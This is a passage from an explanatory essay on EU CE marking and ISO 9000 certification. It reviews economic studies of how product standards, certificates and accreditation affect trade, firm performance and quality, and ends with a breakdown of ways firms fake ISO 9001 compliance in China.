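| D | Runs a quality system for production and final testing | Approves and audits the system |
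| E | Runs a quality system for final inspection and testing only | Approves and audits the system |
| F | Makes products that match the certified type | Tests every item, or a sample from each batch |
| G | Makes a single item | Examines that item |
| H | Runs a quality system covering design, production and testing | Approves and audits the system |

Module B covers only the design, so a maker combines it with one of C to F, which cover production. Each product law offers one or more of these routes and requires more outside checking for products that can do more harm. In D, E and H the notified body mainly examines the firm's procedures, so makers often also hold an ISO 9000 certificate.

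A kettle goes through module A. The maker tests it, or pays a laboratory to, against a standard that covers hazards such as leaking current and boiling dry. It puts the drawings, risk analysis and test results into a technical file and keeps the file for ten years. Then it signs a declaration and applies the mark. One mark covers every law that applies to the kettle, including those on electrical interference and hazardous substances. A company that imports kettles must check that the maker has done all this and add its own name and address. No official examines the kettle before it goes on sale. Market surveillance inspectors check goods already on sale, but they may never examine this one.

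An FFP2 mask, the kind many Europeans wore during the covid pandemic, gets far more scrutiny because someone wearing a faulty one breathes in what it should have stopped. Under module B, the maker sends specimens and a technical file to a notified body, which issues a certificate lasting at most five years. The usual standard allows the filter to let through no more than 6 per cent of a test aerosol. For production, the maker chooses between a variant of module C, in which a notified body checks masks at random at least once a year, and module D, in which the body audits the factory's quality system. The mask carries the letters CE followed by four digits identifying the body that checks production, while the kettle carries only the letters because no outside body had to check it.

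### Trade grew where standards became common

Chen and Mattoo listed every harmonisation directive and mutual recognition agreement among 42 countries between 1986 and 2001, matched each to the industries it covered, and estimated its effect on trade between pairs of countries over time. The countries were the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the 14 largest exporters of manufactured goods outside it.

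Harmonisation raised trade among participating countries. Rich countries outside the group also exported more to them, but developing countries exported less. Chen and Mattoo suggest that a common standard lets an outside maker adapt its product once and sell it in every member country, but raises its costs wherever the new standard is stricter than the old ones. In their model, makers in developing countries pay more to meet a strict standard and gain less from the larger market, so they can end up worse off.

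Mutual recognition had more uniform effects. Makers could follow whichever rules were cheapest to meet, and trade generally rose both inside the group and with outsiders. But where agreements had restrictive rules of origin, which deny the benefit to goods made elsewhere, trade inside the group grew at the expense of outsiders, especially developing countries. The EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand excluded goods from third countries, while under its agreements with the United States and Canada, each side accepted the other's checks on such goods too.

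However, the EU tended to harmonise industries where mutual recognition was failing, so trade in those goods may have been unusually low beforehand, with more room to recover. Japan's inspections present the same difficulty, because officials imposed them when a good's reputation was at its worst.

Schmidt and Steingress (2022) conducted a much broader study in *No double standards*. They matched about 1.1 million standards documents, nearly half of them shared between countries, to trade among 20 industrialised countries and several large emerging ones from 1995 to 2014. They compared how trade in a product changed after two countries adopted the same standard for it with how trade changed where this had not happened. The release of shared standards raised trade in the product by 0.59 per cent on average. That effect is small, but in any year more than 40 per cent of the trade flows in the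 data received new shared standards. They estimate that shared standards added a total of 0.3 percentage points a year to world trade growth, five times the contribution of tariff cuts over the same period.

They checked for reverse causality. Trade in the affected products had not been growing faster beforehand. The estimates also barely changed when they looked separately at European standards, which national bodies must adopt whatever local firms want, or when they used adoption by neighbouring countries as an instrument. The instrument is imperfect because neighbours may respond to the same changes in demand, but this is much stronger evidence than a simple correlation between standards and exports.

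In French customs records, only the largest quarter of exporters sold significantly more, by 1.1 per cent, and no significant number of firms began exporting.

### Why one study finds gains for newcomers and another for giants

Reyes found nearly the opposite for American electronics firms between 1992 and 2004. In 1991 and 1996 CENELEC signed agreements with the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes the worldwide standards, to bring their standards together. The share of CENELEC's standards that were purely European fell from a half in the early 1990s to a quarter in 2008. Comparing industries, Reyes found that American exports to the EU rose more where harmonisation went further, because more firms entered the market. Most of the entrants already exported to developing countries. They were smaller and less productive than the established exporters to Europe, whose sales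 fell.

Whether a firm can sell without meeting the standard explains most of the disagreement. Reyes cites a 1997 industry estimate that certifying one type of machine for the EU cost American makers $92,000 on average. Suppose a maker pays this once and keeps ten cents of every dollar of sales as profit. If it can't enter Europe without paying, it needs European sales of $920,000 to recover the cost. If Europe then adopts the international standard that makers already follow for their other customers, and this removes the cost, a maker expecting sales of only $300,000 can enter. A maker that sells $5 million in Europe has already paid, so it saves nothing, and it faces more rivals.

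Suppose instead that following the standard is optional and raises a firm's sales by a fifth. The firm with $300,000 of sales would spend $92,000 to earn an extra $6,000, so it doesn't follow the standard. The firm with $5 million would earn an extra $100,000, so it does. If the large firm's sales came equally from two countries with different standards, each standard would cost $92,000 and bring in only $50,000, and the firm would follow neither. A shared standard therefore helps the large firm but not the small one.

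Schmidt and Steingress make this distinction in their model. Most of the standards they study are voluntary and cover things like paper sizes and screw threads. In the model, when a shared standard is compulsory, the number of exporters changes and small exporters gain the most. Every exporter also sells more, which does not fit Reyes's finding that sales fell among established firms. Reyes attributes that fall to newcomers taking some of their customers. The samples also differ, since Reyes's American firms were outside the EU trying to get in, while the French firms in Schmidt and Steingress were already inside it.

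Reyes is more useful to a government that wants to help smaller exporters, because foreign safety rules are usually mandatory. But none of these studies measures whether buyers trust the CE mark. They count documents and agreements, and a firm can follow a standard without anyone checking, or break one and apply the mark anyway. Trade can also grow simply because firms no longer have to make two versions of a product. The nearest thing to evidence about trust is Schmidt and Steingress's finding, which they call suggestive, that standards meant to signal quality or inform buyers raised trade more than others.

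### Stricter rules, uneven checks

The political scientist David Vogel found in *Trading Up* (1995) that when European countries with different safety rules formed a single market, the rules got stricter, with no race to the bottom. Chen and Mattoo report his evidence from car emissions, chemicals and packaging, where common EU standards were often slightly below what Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted and above what Italy, Britain and Spain preferred. They also cite a 1998 Commission review, which found that the common standard was higher than most members' original standards in most of the industries it covered.

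The treaty's health and safety exemption helps explain this. It let Germany keep refusing goods it thought unsafe, so a weak common standard would not have opened the German market to Italian or British makers. Governments with looser rules had to accept stricter ones to gain that access. A country without a large market to withhold would have had much less bargaining power.

Checking did not improve along with the rules. The Commission's 2007 impact assessment found that notified bodies interpreted the same safety requirements differently, and that manufacturers shopped around for cheap or less rigorous ones. Industry, officials and even notified bodies doubted that all notified bodies were competent, and 60 per cent of participants in the assessment's consultation thought governments did not monitor them enough. In response, the 2008 framework set common criteria for notified bodies and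 a single set of accreditation rules. But in 2010, French inspectors found a company filling CE-marked breast implants with unapproved silicone.

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that EU rules have a California effect worldwide, because companies often find it cheaper to apply them everywhere than to make several versions of a product. She expects this only where the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rules are strict, buyers cannot move away, and making separate versions for other markets is costly.

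Ordinary manufactured goods often fail the last of these conditions. A factory can fit a better thermostat to the kettles it sends to Europe and a cheaper one to the rest. Chen and Mattoo assume in their model that makers produce different versions for markets with different standards, and the fall in developing countries' exports suggests that many makers did not upgrade at all. Reyes's evidence on electronics standards is ambiguous too. The share of purely European standards halved, but the agreements behind the change also made it easier for European standards to become international ones, so the figures can't show whether Europe adopted international standards or the reverse.

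Britain is a clearer example of the EU market's influence. After leaving the EU it introduced its own mark, UKCA, in 2021, and planned to make it compulsory. In 2023 the government decided to keep accepting the CE mark indefinitely for most of the goods concerned. Manufacturers did not want to pay for a second mark to sell in a smaller market. Because British product rules were still almost the same as the EU's, this is better evidence that sellers value a recognised mark than that a country with different rules would drop them. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also apply the framework, but a treaty requires them to. In its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022), the Commission counts the global relevance of EU rules among the framework's benefits, but concedes that it cannot quantify those benefits.

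### What the mark tells a buyer

In 2003 the Commission listed misunderstanding of the CE mark's value and role among four weaknesses of the system. Consumer groups have long complained that shoppers wrongly take it for a quality label, or for a sign that an authority has tested the product. Like Japan's camera sticker, it can't help shoppers choose between products, because every kettle lawfully on sale has one. German shoppers who want more assurance can look for the GS mark, which a maker may use only after an approved body has tested the product. Makers would have little reason to pay for that test if the CE mark already persuaded their customers.

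By 2022 the Commission had concluded that the framework met all four of its specific objectives, including making the mark clearer and more credible. Its evaluation relied on a contractor's study, consultations, interviews and case studies covering 2014 to 2020. It left out market surveillance, which another law now governs. But when nobody checks a product before sale, surveillance is the main way to learn whether the maker's declaration is true. The evaluation is therefore better evidence that firms and officials find the rules workable than that the mark deserves to be believed.

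*European product act* (Ashton 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products for every million inhabitants in 2024, or about 46,000 in the whole EU. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports that year, about one in 12,000, down from 203 per million in 2022. Imports grew as shoppers ordered directly from foreign websites, with low-value parcels entering the EU rising from 1.4 billion in 2022 to 5.8 billion in 2025.

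At those rates, border checks do little to deter a careless maker. If skipping the safety work saves €1 per item and officers check one item in 12,000, the penalty would have to exceed €12,000 per item caught to make the work worth doing. Inspectors do better than chance because they pick suspicious goods, and a well-known brand also risks its reputation. But a seller who can close one online shop and open another loses very little if caught. For that seller, the mark costs little more than the printing, which is even less than the lax certifier's certificate costs in the invented market of careful and careless sellers.

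Between April and June 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces. Of these, 55 per cent broke the rules, and 84 per cent of those tested in laboratories were dangerous. The authorities had chosen products at particular risk of breaking the rules, so the figures do not describe toys in general. Alerts about dangerous products across the EU reached 4,671 in 2025, more than double the number in 2022. Some of that increase may come from more checking, and more than a third of the alerts concerned cosmetics, which do not carry the CE mark.

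Every EU country has to recognise the CE mark, so it meets this condition for a certificate to pay better than Japan's sticker ever did. It also meets the condition that buyers can't judge the goods for themselves, since they can't tell whether a kettle is well insulated. The condition that careless sellers should find the certificate hard to get holds for FFP2 masks but largely fails for module A. The condition that a certifier should lose by passing bad goods also largely fails there, because module A has no certifier. The maker is liable instead, which works only if an injured customer can find the maker and sue.

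The tests are a relative strength of CE marking. Harmonised standards for kettles and masks measure the product under conditions close to use, and the presumption of conformity gives makers a reason to run the tests. But the framework concentrates on when a product first goes on sale. In its evaluation, the Commission asked how well this suits products that change afterwards through repair, software updates or continued training of machine learning models. Unlike a mask, connected devices and the AI systems that now also fall under CE marking can change after they are tested.

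### The revision so far

The EU is now revising the framework. Cooley's *Proposed revision of EU's New Legislative Framework for CE-marked products* (2025), a law firm's briefing, counts 30 EU laws that follow the framework's template, up from 23 and a delegated act in the 2022 evaluation, so any change will affect many products. The Commission grouped its reviews of the framework, market surveillance and the system for writing standards under the name "European Product Act", and planned to publish all three proposals in the third quarter of 2026.

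The Commission's proposal on standards came slightly late, on 6 October. Writing a European standard takes six years on average, and the Commission hopes to cut that to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It wants firmer deadlines, free access to the standards, and permission for makers to rely on interim documents while a full standard is being written. The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may issue "common specifications", its own technical rules for cases where the standards bodies have not delivered. Industry groups dislike these because they prefer to do the drafting themselves. In a June deal on a separate set of product laws, lawmakers allowed the Commission to write such rules without first asking the standards bodies, but only as a last resort and only for 48 months.

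Faster standards would help honest makers, who now wait years for an easy way to show that a new type of product is lawful. They would do little about sellers who ignore the standards, for whom the plans for enforcement matter more. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft in September that would make online marketplaces liable, charge a fee for market surveillance and centralise enforcement. Liability would give marketplaces a reason to check their sellers, and marketplaces, unlike many sellers, could not easily disappear.

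The Commission also wants to expand the digital product passport, an online record attached to each product, which becomes compulsory for electric vehicle batteries and some other batteries in February 2027. A passport could make a missing technical file easier to spot, though a dishonest maker can falsify the record as easily as the mark. In April 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, concluded that the problem with market surveillance was enforcement, not the rules. The 2008 framework will govern the mark until the European Parliament and the member states adopt a new one.

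## ISO 9000 spreads, and economists measure what it did to trade

Some CE modules require quality systems, for which the EU could use a standard that ISO had published in 1987. Firms far outside Europe have since obtained ISO 9000 certificates, most without being legally required to. This makes ISO 9000 the easiest of the three schemes to test, because the number of certificates varies widely between countries and years, and economists can compare it with trade. By contrast, nobody counts CE marks, and every camera that Japan exported had to pass inspection.

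### What the auditor checks

ISO 9001 applies to any organisation, whatever it makes. *Why Is ISO 9001 the Universal Standard?*, a page from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the standard's core as a system that documents an organisation's processes, procedures and responsibilities for reaching its quality objectives. A maker of brake hoses, for example, would write down how it checks incoming rubber, who may release a finished batch, and what happens to a hose that fails. It would also have to follow those procedures and keep records to prove it. The customer's order or the law, rather than the standard, sets the pressure a hose must withstand, and the certificate means that the factory has a documented way of meeting that requirement.

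Until 2000, a firm chose among three certificates, ISO 9001, 9002 and 9003, depending on how much of its work it wanted to cover. ISO then merged them into one, and trade studies treat them all as the same. A new edition replaced the 2015 text in 2026. According to ISO, it puts more weight on leadership, quality culture and risk management.

To get a certificate, a firm hires a certifier, whose auditor compares the firm's written procedures with what people on the site do. Grajek (2004), in *Diffusion of ISO 9000 standards and international trade*, cites research on American factories, which took between 9 and 28 months to get certified. About 35 to 40 per cent of sites failed their first audit. A factory with 100 workers could expect to spend about $50,000, while firms with sales of $100 million to $500 million spent $300,000 on average. So the certificate was hard to get in America in the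 1990s, though a site that failed could fix the faults and try again.

### From Europe outwards

Europe's single-market programme of 1992 gave ISO 9000 its first big push. Makers had to put the CE mark on their goods by a deadline that fell between 1992 and 1995, depending on the product. An ISO 9000 certificate made the mark easier to get, but having the mark did not help a firm get the certificate. European governments also used ISO 9000 to judge firms that bid for public contracts.

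Private buyers spread ISO 9000 further. Multinational companies asked their suppliers for certificates, and those suppliers' rivals then needed them too. Suppliers sometimes welcomed this, as when American carmakers adopted the ISO standard for their suppliers and it replaced three other quality standards.

Some American critics suspected that Europe had designed ISO 9000 to keep American goods out. Every EU country has its own vote in ISO, while the United States has only one, and Europeans usually chaired the committees that wrote the standards. Clougherty and Grajek tested this suspicion, which they call the "Fortress Europe" hypothesis.

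The number of certificates grew from about 343,000 in 1999 to nearly 777,000 in 2005, and ISO (2017) counted 1,106,356 at the end of 2016. In 2023 the total fell by 428,000, to about 830,000, but Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number* attributes the fall to missing data from China, whose certification body reported no certificates. The latest count, from a summary by the certifier GlobalSTD, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), is 1,474,118 certificates covering 2,321,640 sites.

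 Most of the apparent jump from 2023 comes from China's return to the figures.

Certificates are also spread unevenly across countries. At the end of 2005 Italy had 98,028, more than twice as many as the United States. China had the most of any country, 143,823, but that was only 110 per million people, compared with 1,673 in Italy. Trade studies use the count per head, in which a certificate for a workshop counts the same as one for a car plant.

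### Three ways a certificate can change trade

Clougherty and Grajek added certificates to a gravity model of trade between 91 countries in 1995, 2000 and 2005. Their data cover about 80 per cent of world trade and 99 per cent of ISO 9000 certificates. The part of the model that concerns certificates is

$$\ln X_{ij} = \beta_1 \ln C_i + \beta_2 \ln C_j + \beta_3 \ln C_i \ln C_j + \dots$$

where $X_{ij}$ is what country $i$ exports to country $j$, and $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the certificates per million people in each. The three terms stand for three channels.

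The first is the signal. $\beta_1$ is positive if certificates persuade foreign buyers that a country's firms are careful, or if they make those firms more efficient. The model can't separate these two effects.

The second channel, the customers' own certificates, can raise or lower exports. When firms in the buying country adopt ISO 9000, exporters learn what those firms expect and no longer face different quality demands from each customer. But an exporter without a certificate has to pay for one or lose the sale. If the cost of certification outweighs these benefits, $\beta_2$ is negative.

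The third is what researchers call a common language. A certified buyer knows what a certified supplier's records contain and how to read them, so the two can do business with less explanation and checking. This helps only when both sides have certificates, which is why the model multiplies the two counts together.

### Four per cent more exports for twice the certificates

In Clougherty and Grajek's preferred estimate, $\beta_1$ is 0.11 and $\beta_3$ is 0.04, both statistically significant. $\beta_2$ is also 0.04 but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. By these estimates, an exporting country gains more from its certificates when its customers hold more certificates.

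These coefficients overstate the gain, however, because they leave out how trade between two countries depends on their trade with others. A country that becomes easier to buy from can't sell more to everyone without limit, and its rivals may be certifying too. Clougherty and Grajek correct for this by considering each pair's trade relative to trade with the rest of the world. The correction lowers the average elasticity of exports with respect to the exporter's own certificates, across all pairs, from 0.27 to 0.075.

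For almost every country the corrected figure is close to 0.06, so doubling certificates per head goes with about 4 per cent more exports. By comparison, Chinese exports grew by an average of 17.2 per cent a year between 1978 and 2011, according to Sun and Ouyang's *International Standards For Exporting Firms* (2014). At that rate they grew by 4 per cent about every three months.

The United States has the highest elasticity, at 0.146, or about 11 per cent more exports for a doubling. This probably reflects the size of its economy rather than special foreign trust in American certificates, because the correction weights each country by its share of world output. The next highest figures belong to Japan, Germany, Britain and France, which were the next largest economies in that order.

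Certificates in the customer's country have much less even effects.

| Exporter | Certificates per million people, 2005 | Change in exports if it doubles its own certificates | Change in exports to a customer country that doubles its certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 757 | +5% | +9% |
| Germany | 483 | +6% | +6% |
| Japan | 421 | +8% | +4% |
| United States | 149 | +11% | +3% |
| China | 110 | +5% | −2% |
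| Mexico | 28 | +4% | −3% |
| India | 23 | +4% | −4% |
| Bangladesh | 4 | +4% | −13% |

The last figure is negative for 46 of the 91 countries, nearly all of them developing or former communist. When Australian firms adopt ISO 9000, selling to them becomes much easier for Italian suppliers, most of whose domestic competitors are also certified, but hardly easier for Bangladeshi ones. Australia's spending does not grow to match, so the Italian suppliers take sales from the Bangladeshi ones. Twenty-two of the thirty countries that gain most from their customers' certificates are European. Total world trade still rises, but the distribution of the gains gives the American critics some support.

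### Can ISO 14000 isolate the cause?

Reverse causation is an obvious concern with these results, since firms often certify because a foreign customer asks them to. Lasting differences between countries, such as better institutions, also inflate the simple correlation. Clougherty and Grajek get a coefficient of 0.21 on the exporter's certificates when they compare countries at a given moment, but 0.07 when they follow the same pairs of countries over time, so about two thirds of the apparent effect came from those differences.

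Clougherty and Grajek dealt with the rest by using ISO 14000, a family of standards for environmental management, as an instrument. The same national bodies supervise certification to both standards, so a country where firms can easily get one certificate tends to have many of the other. They argue that firms adopt ISO 14000 because of environmental policy at home, and that exports have little to do with it. They cite Prakash and Potoski, who found that a country's export orientation did not affect its number of ISO 14000 certificates.

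The instrument, ISO 14000 certificates, may carry over some of the reverse causation it is meant to remove. Prakash and Potoski also found that ISO 9000 certificates lead to ISO 14000 ones, so if exports raise the first, they should indirectly raise the second. A foreign buyer who insists on a quality certificate can also insist on an environmental one. The instrument is also much weaker at predicting changes within a pair of countries than differences between pairs, so Clougherty and Grajek built their predictions from the differences between pairs.

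Oddly, the estimates also rose, $\beta_1$ from 0.06 to 0.11 and $\beta_3$ from 0.01 to 0.04. If exports were causing certificates, removing that influence should have shrunk the estimated effect. Clougherty and Grajek fairly point out that the direction of the bias is hard to predict when the model contains a common-language term. But the fourfold rise in that term matters a great deal, because the differences between countries in the table depend on it.

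Another reason for caution is that the estimated effect of a free trade agreement on exports falls from about 16 per cent without the instrument to 4 per cent with it, and is no longer statistically significant. Many of the pairs with agreements are European countries with many certificates each, so the common-language term may be picking up the effect of European integration.

The coefficient on the exporter's own certificates is positive and significant in all twelve versions of the model, with and without the instrument. I trust that result more than the ranking of winners and losers, though some reverse causation could remain in every version.

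### Who vouches for the certifier

A foreign buyer may also wonder whether the certifier did its job. Blind, Mangelsdorf and Pohlisch examined this in *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade*, using trade data from 1999 to 2012. National accreditors can join an arrangement to accept certificates issued under one another's supervision. Existing members review an accreditor's work before admitting it. Sixteen accreditors signed in 1998, and 78 had signed by April 2017.

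More ISO 9000 certificates in the exporting country were associated with more exports, whether trade was between rich countries, between poor countries, or from one group to the other, with elasticities between 0.25 and 0.34. These estimates do not account for competition from other exporters, so the right comparison is with the 0.27 that Clougherty and Grajek found before correcting for it.

Membership of the arrangement made a clear difference only in trade among less developed countries. There, the exporter's elasticity was about 0.49 if its accreditor had signed and 0.25 if it had not. Certificates in the importing country increased imports only if that country's accreditor had signed. When both accreditors had signed, part of the benefit disappeared. Blind and colleagues offer several explanations but do not choose among them.

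For sales from less developed to developed countries, the route that most governments care about, membership added 0.12, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Blind and colleagues suggest that companies in rich countries have their own ways of checking suppliers. They cite a case study of Pakistani surgical instrument makers, whose multinational customers kept monitoring quality even though the makers held ISO certificates. The customers doubted the local certifiers, which Pakistan had no effective system for supervising.

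This study also has weaknesses. It counts OECD members as developed and all other countries as less developed, which puts Singapore in the same group as Malawi. It also uses membership in the parallel ISO 14000 arrangement as an instrument for membership in the ISO 9000 one. The same national accreditors decide whether to join each, so a country that reforms its institutions while its trade is growing could well join both.

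### An earlier study that found gains only for poorer exporters

A few years earlier, Clougherty and Grajek (2006) had reached a more favorable conclusion for developing countries in *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI*, which followed trade and foreign investment among 52 countries from 1995 to 2002. They found that certificates in the exporting country raised exports only from developing to developed countries, with an elasticity of 0.116, or 0.063 when they looked at changes from one year to the next. Certificates in the customer's country had no effect.

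Their explanation was that a German exporter can rely on banks, trade associations and export agencies to introduce it to foreign buyers and vouch for it. An exporter in a poor country often has none of these, so buyers learn more from its certificate. Clougherty and Grajek concluded that the spread of ISO 9000 might reduce inequality between countries, nearly the opposite of what they wrote in 2012.

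The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. For a developing country's own certificates, the later study gives an elasticity of about 0.055, very close to the earlier study's 0.063. The losses in the later study come from certificates in the customer's country. A Guatemalan exporter can therefore gain by getting certified and still lose exports as certificates spread in the countries it sells to.

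Differences in method explain much of the rest. The earlier study left out trade between developing countries, did not control for common language and used no instrumental variable. It also used yearly data, which would miss some of a certificate's effect if it takes several years to win customers. The later study compared years five apart to capture such slower effects. The one significant result for exports was also the one where a check found signs of reverse causation or similar problems in the certificate figures.

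### What happens to a firm that certifies

National totals can't show whether the certified firms were the ones that exported more. Sun and Ouyang studied 9,909 firms in Zhejiang, a large exporting province in eastern China. Of these, 4,686 held a certificate from 2005 to 2007 and 5,223 never had one. In 2007 the certified firms exported an average of 72 million yuan, against 41 million for the others, but they were also larger and older.

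Sun and Ouyang therefore matched each certified firm with uncertified ones of similar size, age, wages, ownership and past exports. In 2007, certified firms exported about a third more than their matches. They had already exported about 5 per cent more in 2005, so the gap that opened after 2005 was somewhat smaller.

The gain was largest in low-technology industries such as textiles, at about 45 per cent, and not statistically significant in high-technology ones. Sun and Ouyang had expected the reverse, because complicated products are harder to judge. They attribute the result to high-technology firms having other ways to prove themselves, such as patents. They also found no significant gain for state-owned firms, but only 63 of those were certified, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

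The gain of a third is for certified firms, while the 4 per cent is for a whole country's exports, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If firms accounting for a tenth of a country's exports get certified and each then exports a third more, the country's exports rise by only about 3 per cent. They rise by less if the certified firms take some of those sales from uncertified firms in the same country.

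Matching also can't account for what Sun and Ouyang could not observe, such as a manager's ambition. An owner who has decided to sell abroad may get a certificate, hire salespeople and visit trade fairs. Studies of Argentine and Pakistani firms that also found certified firms exported more have the same problem.

The clearest evidence that exporting can cause certification comes from Mexico. In *Trade, Quality Upgrading, and Wage Inequality in the Mexican Manufacturing Sector* (2008), Eric Verhoogen studied how factories responded when the peso collapsed in December 1994, which made Mexican goods cheaper abroad for reasons outside any factory's control. Factories that had been more productive before the collapse increased their exports more than the others did, and they also adopted ISO 9000 certification faster. The chance to export came first. The certificates may still have helped those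 factories sell, but anyone who simply compared certified with uncertified factories would have credited the certificates with export growth that the peso's collapse caused.

### Where the certificate counts

One of the five conditions for a certificate to be worthwhile is that the destination recognises it. In principle, ISO 9000 meets this condition well, because it has one text for the whole world and an arrangement between accreditors. But each customer decides whether to accept an ISO 9000 certificate, whereas every EU country must accept the CE mark.

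Clougherty and Grajek estimated that if Australia had 10 per cent more ISO 9000 certificates, its exports would rise by 1.6 per cent to Britain, 1 per cent to the United States and 0.4 per cent to Mexico. Exports to Guatemala would fall by 0.6 per cent as Australian firms sold more elsewhere. Certificates help exports most in countries where many firms already hold them.

Clougherty and Grajek attribute this to the common language, but in their 2006 study they mention a finding that fits poorly with that explanation. Research on ISO 14000 found that companies with certified suppliers were no more likely than others to be certified themselves. If the same is true of ISO 9000, many buyers who ask for the certificate aren't certified and have never learned the common language. The number of certificates in a country may then mainly reflect how used its buyers are to asking for them. The certificate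 would still be valuable to an exporter selling there, but the exporter could infer little from this about whether those buyers read the records behind it.

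## Did ISO 9000 improve quality or produce paperwork?

The certified factories in Zhejiang exported about a third more than similar factories without certificates. Even if certification caused the whole difference, it could have done so in two ways. Preparing for the audit may have improved the factories, because a firm that has to write down how it works tends to find waste and mistakes. Or the factories may not have changed, and the certificates may have shown foreign buyers which ones were already good. The distinction matters to a government that wants safer goods, even if it doesn't matter to an exporter.

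A certificate can raise both exports and the average quality of exported goods without improving any factory's products. Suppose ten factories, five careful and five careless, each sell 10 machines a year abroad. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they order cautiously. Then a certificate appears that only the careful factories can get. Buyers drop the careless factories and order 30 machines from each careful one. Exports rise from 100 to 150 machines, and tests at the port show a large improvement because all the machines now come from careful factories, up from half. The careless factories still sell the same machines at home.

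### Telling a better factory from a better-known one

If certification improves a factory, the factory's costs should start falling while it prepares for certification, before it has a certificate to show buyers. If certification only informs buyers, costs should stay the same and sales should rise after the certificate arrives, with the largest rise for firms that buyers knew least about.

Some evidence fits the idea that certificates inform buyers. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) cites work by Terlaak and King, who treat ISO 9000 as a signal and found sales growth partly consistent with that view. It also cites Docking and Dowen, who found that small American firms' share prices rose when they announced their first certificate, while larger firms' prices did not respond. Investors already know a lot about large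 companies, so they learned less from the news. But investors may also have expected small firms to gain more from improving their procedures.

Corbett and colleagues ran a larger test on American manufacturers with publicly traded shares. They took a registry of 21,482 certified sites, running to 1997, and matched the names to company accounts, much of it by hand, which took more than two years. They then gave each certified firm a partner: an uncertified firm in the same industry, with similar assets and a similar return on assets (operating profit as a share of what the firm owns) two years before certification. That left 554 firms. The gain they measured is

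$$A = (P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}) - (Q_{\text{after}} - Q_{\text{before}})$$

where $P$ is the certified firm's return, $Q$ is its partner's, and "before" is two years before certification. If a certified firm goes from 15 to 16 per cent while its partner goes from 15 to 13, $A$ is 3 percentage points.

| From two years before certification to | Firms | Gain in return on assets over partner (points) | Change in production cost as a share of sales, relative to partner (points) |
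|---|---|---|---|
| Year of certification | 554 | +2.1 | −1.0 |
| One year after | 363 | +1.9 | −1.3 |
| Two years after | 233 | +3.2 | −2.5 |
| Three years after | 147 | +3.9 | −3.3 |

A gain of 3.9 points is large for firms that started with a return of 15.7 per cent. But the firms in the table change from row to row, so the rows can't be read as steady progress. The accounts ended in 1997, so only firms that had certified by 1994 had a third year to report. After certification, firms made no clear further gain on their partners from one year to the next. The larger third-year figure probably has a lot to do with which firms were left.

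The size of the gain also depends on how one picks the comparison firms. Corbett and colleagues tried six methods, and the certified firms' lead in the third year ranged from 2.3 to 9.0 points. The lead was statistically significant every time, so certified firms probably did pull ahead, but the 3.9-point figure is one estimate from a wide range.

They attribute the gain mainly to productivity. Sales grew faster around the time of certification, but so did assets, and sales per dollar of assets showed no lasting rise. Production costs, which began at 63 per cent of sales, fell by 3.3 percentage points more than at the partner firms.

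That could be improvement inside the factory, but it could also be higher prices, because the measure is a ratio of costs to sales. If goods cost 63 to make and sell for 100, the ratio falls by the same amount whether the cost drops to 59.7 or the price rises to about 105.5. Customers who paid a little extra for a certified supplier would produce the same figure without any change in the factory. Timing helps only slightly in separating the two explanations, because in the year before the certificate arrived, when customers had no reason to pay more, the average cost advantage was just 0.2 points.

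In many cases the certified firms' returns barely rose, while those of the firms they were matched with fell. Corbett and colleagues infer that the certificate works like an entry requirement, which lets a firm keep competing for orders but does not win them. A less flattering explanation is that managers who expect bad years don't spend money on certification. Matching firms on past profits can't rule that out.

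Results from other countries are weaker. Corbett and colleagues cite studies that found no financial effect in Brazil or Spain. Research on Basque firms found that more profitable firms were more likely to seek certification, but that certification did not make them more profitable. Corbett and colleagues think they could detect an effect because they studied far more firms and matched them on earlier performance. They may be right, but the Basque result is what we would expect if the firms that got certified were mostly those already doing well.

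### Jobs, pay and injuries

Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California and looked at what happened to workers, which is somewhat closer to safety than profits are. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were afterwards far less likely to go out of business than those that did not. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, jobs, payroll and average pay.

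The survival result is the most striking, but it is also the easiest to attribute to selection, because an owner who is thinking of closing has no reason to get certified. The growth result has the same problem to a lesser degree.

An owner's ambitions are a less likely explanation for a change in injuries. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted ISO 9001, but total injury costs did not, possibly because the injuries avoided were mostly minor. ISO 9001 is a quality standard and is not designed to prevent injuries, so a small effect does not count against it. But if documented procedures made work more careful in general, they would probably have prevented some expensive accidents too.

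None of these figures measures the number of defective goods. The link from ISO 9000 to defects is also indirect, because the standard rests on the premise that firms with clear, documented procedures make more consistent goods. A maker of brake hoses can follow its procedures faithfully and produce the same mediocre hose every day. That consistency helps a carmaker plan, but it does not improve the hose.

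### Passing the audit without changing the work

The hose maker can also get the certificate without following the procedures. It hires a consultant, who takes an earlier client's manual and changes the company's name. The manual says that a technician tests each delivery of rubber and signs a form, but nobody does the tests. Shortly before the auditor's visit, a clerk fills in a year's worth of forms so that the records agree with the manual. To discover this, the auditor would have to leave the office, go to the loading bay, ask who does the testing and watch it happen.

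Between September 2014 and January 2016, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral interviewed 40 quality managers, consultants and auditors who worked in China or with Chinese suppliers. They heard many accounts of this kind, which they sorted into four types of fake in *Faking ISO 9001 in China* (2019).

| Type | What the firm has | What a buyer learns by asking the certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | A copy of a real certificate with the name altered | That it is false |
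| Unaccredited | A certificate from a body that no recognised accreditor has approved | That it is genuine, unless the buyer also checks the accreditor |
| Paperwork only | A certificate from an accredited certifier, based on a generic manual | That it is genuine |
| Implemented but not in use | A system written for the firm, with invented records for each audit | That it is genuine |

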